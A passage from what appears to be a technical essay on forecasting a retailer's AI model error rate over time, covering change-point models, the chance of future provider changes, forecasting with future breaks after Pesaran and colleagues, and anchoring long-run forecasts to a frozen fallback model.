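Suppose the retailer's error rate climbs steadily from 2% to 4% over a year. A single jump halfway through, from 2.5% to 3.5%, explains 75% of the variation in the rate, and three evenly spaced jumps explain 94%. The step model fits well, but its forecast is too low. Staff who grade 5,200 answers a year would expect the following in the second year.

| Basis of the forecast | Bad answers in the second year |
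|---|---|
| One jump, last rate 3.5% | 182 |
| Three jumps, last rate 3.75% | 195 |
| The rise stops at 4% | 208 |
| The rise continues to 6% | 260 |

Several small jumps in the same direction are a warning sign, especially if the model keeps adding jumps as the retailer grades more answers.

*Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (Romano, Rigaill and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with about 4,000 readings from a probe lowered into a borehole. The readings jump where one layer of rock meets another, but they also wander within each layer. A standard method found far too many jumps. With a stricter threshold it found fewer, but still too many.

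In their own model, the level takes a small random step at every observation and occasionally jumps, and the noise can be correlated. If β is the penalty for adding a jump, a move counts as a jump only when it is more than √β times the typical random step. This model gave a much more plausible set of layers, although the results were compared only by eye. It assumes normally distributed noise, so it would suit weekly counts in the hundreds better than the retailer's counts of two or three. Its forecast stays centred on the latest level and grows more uncertain with time, so projecting a steady climb like the retailer's would still require adding a slope.

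### How long will the new rate last?

Even a precise estimate of the new rate is useful only until the next shift. Xie notes that a deployed language model's behaviour may keep changing after a change-point. Chauvin and colleagues found an average of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year in their monitoring. If changes arrive independently at that constant rate, the chance of none in t years is exp(−0.86t).

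| Changes per year | No change in six months | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 (upper bound for OpenAI) | 81% | 65% | 42% |
| 0.86 (all endpoints) | 65% | 42% | 18% |
| 2.2 (Fireworks) | 33% | 11% | 1% |

At the average rate of change, there is an 85% chance of no change during the retailer's ten weeks. A forecast that holds the last failure rate constant for two years depends on there being no change in that time, and the chance of that is less than one in five.

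If only half of the 0.86 changes a year affect the error rate, the first row applies. But the monitoring could not detect changes in the retailer's own documents or in what its customers ask.

### Forecasting with future breaks

Economists have the same problem with interest rates and inflation. In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006) allow for future breaks when they forecast a series. They estimate the chance of a break in each period from how long past regimes lasted. They also assume that every regime's parameters come from a common "meta distribution", which they estimate from the past regimes. Their forecast averages over simulated futures. In some, the present regime continues, and in others one or more breaks occur and each new regime gets parameters drawn from the meta distribution. The present regime gets less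 weight the further ahead they forecast.

In a 2004 working paper, Pesaran and colleagues tested the method on US Treasury bill rates. The data from 1947 to 1997 contained six breaks, and they forecast each of the next 60 months from the end of 1997. Their typical error was 1.37 percentage points when they allowed for future breaks and 1.58 when they ignored them. About 10% of outcomes should fall outside a forecast's 5% to 95% range. The share was 18% for the forecasts that allowed for future breaks and 35% for those that ignored them. For 2001 and 2002, after interest rates had fallen sharply, the shares were 0% and 67%, respectively.

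All 60 forecasts start from the same month and cover the same fall in interest rates, so this is closer to one test than to 60. Pesaran and colleagues expect the simpler method to do well when the last regime is long enough to measure precisely and a new break within the forecast period is very unlikely.

A version for failure rates would go as follows:

1. Draw a current failure rate from the posterior distribution.
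2. Draw the time until the next change from an exponential distribution with rate λ.
3. Draw a new failure rate from the distribution of rates in past regimes, then repeat steps 2 and 3 until the end of the forecast.
4. Add up the hazard along this path, convert it to a survival curve, and average the curves over thousands of paths.

For repeated failures, the expected total over a period T has a simple formula:

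θ̄T + (θ_now − θ̄)(1 − exp(−λT))/λ,

where θ_now is the current rate and θ̄ is the average rate across regimes. Suppose the retailer knows that its current rate is 5 bad answers a week, and that the rates in past regimes averaged 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5. With 0.86 changes a year, the forecasts are as follows, and the standard deviations include chance variation in the counts.

| Period | Constant rate: expected failures | Standard deviation | With future breaks: expected failures | Standard deviation |
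|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks | 50 | 7 | 48 | 9 |
| One year | 260 | 16 | 226 | 52 |
| Two years | 520 | 23 | 411 | 109 |

Future breaks hardly matter over ten weeks. Over a year they more than triple the standard deviation.

The weak point is the distribution of past rates. Pesaran and colleagues had seven regimes to learn from, but the retailer has seen two at most, so it would have to guess the standard deviation of 1.5 or borrow it from other systems.

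Drawing each new failure rate independently also describes repairs badly, because a rollback returns the rate to its old level. Pesaran and colleagues mention an older kind of model in which the same regimes recur. Its estimates are more efficient if regimes do recur, but inconsistent if they don't. An operator would probably need to estimate separately how often normal and degraded periods end. The six faults that Anthropic described in 2025 and 2026 lasted about 17 days on average. If degraded periods end at that rate, the chance that one lasts ten weeks is about 2%, compared with the 85% calculated above. The true chance is probably higher than 2%, since postmortems cover only repaired faults.

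The survival model by Hardcastle and colleagues also includes future change-points, with a frequency informed by the observed period. Each new hazard is based on the previous one instead of being drawn independently. Unless the model pulls the hazard towards plausible values, its intervals for the hazard keep widening the further ahead it projects. In the method above, the uncertainty about the rate stops growing once a break is almost certain to have occurred.

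### What could anchor the long run?

Medical forecasters can anchor their forecasts to background mortality, the death rates of the general population. Cooney and White build these rates into the hazard after the last change-point. Hardcastle and colleagues can pull the hazard along a Gompertz curve, which rises exponentially with age, roughly as mortality does in the general population. Population death rates make a good anchor because they are estimated from very large numbers of deaths, change slowly and don't depend on the drug under study.

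AI systems have no equivalent of a life table. The average failure rate of similar systems is a weak substitute, because operators define failure differently and providers change their endpoints at very different rates. Grading errors also limit how low the recorded rate can fall. If staff wrongly mark 1% of good answers as bad, the recorded rate will stay at about 1% or higher, however good the assistant becomes.

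The operator's policy can limit the error rate. If the retailer switches the assistant off whenever its error rate passes 8%, the rate cannot stay far above 8% for long while the assistant is running. This works only if staff detect the rise quickly. Withdrawing a failing system also creates the censoring problem described earlier.

A fallback system would be a better anchor. The retailer could keep an open-weight model on its own servers, with its software frozen, and regularly test it on a sample of current questions. If the fallback gets 2.5% of them wrong, the retailer can return to about that error rate by switching to it, whatever the supplier does to the main model. Like background mortality, this rate does not depend on the system whose failure rate is being projected. It would still rise if customers asked harder questions or the fallback's reference documents went out of date, so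 last year's measurement would be a poor guide to next year's rate.
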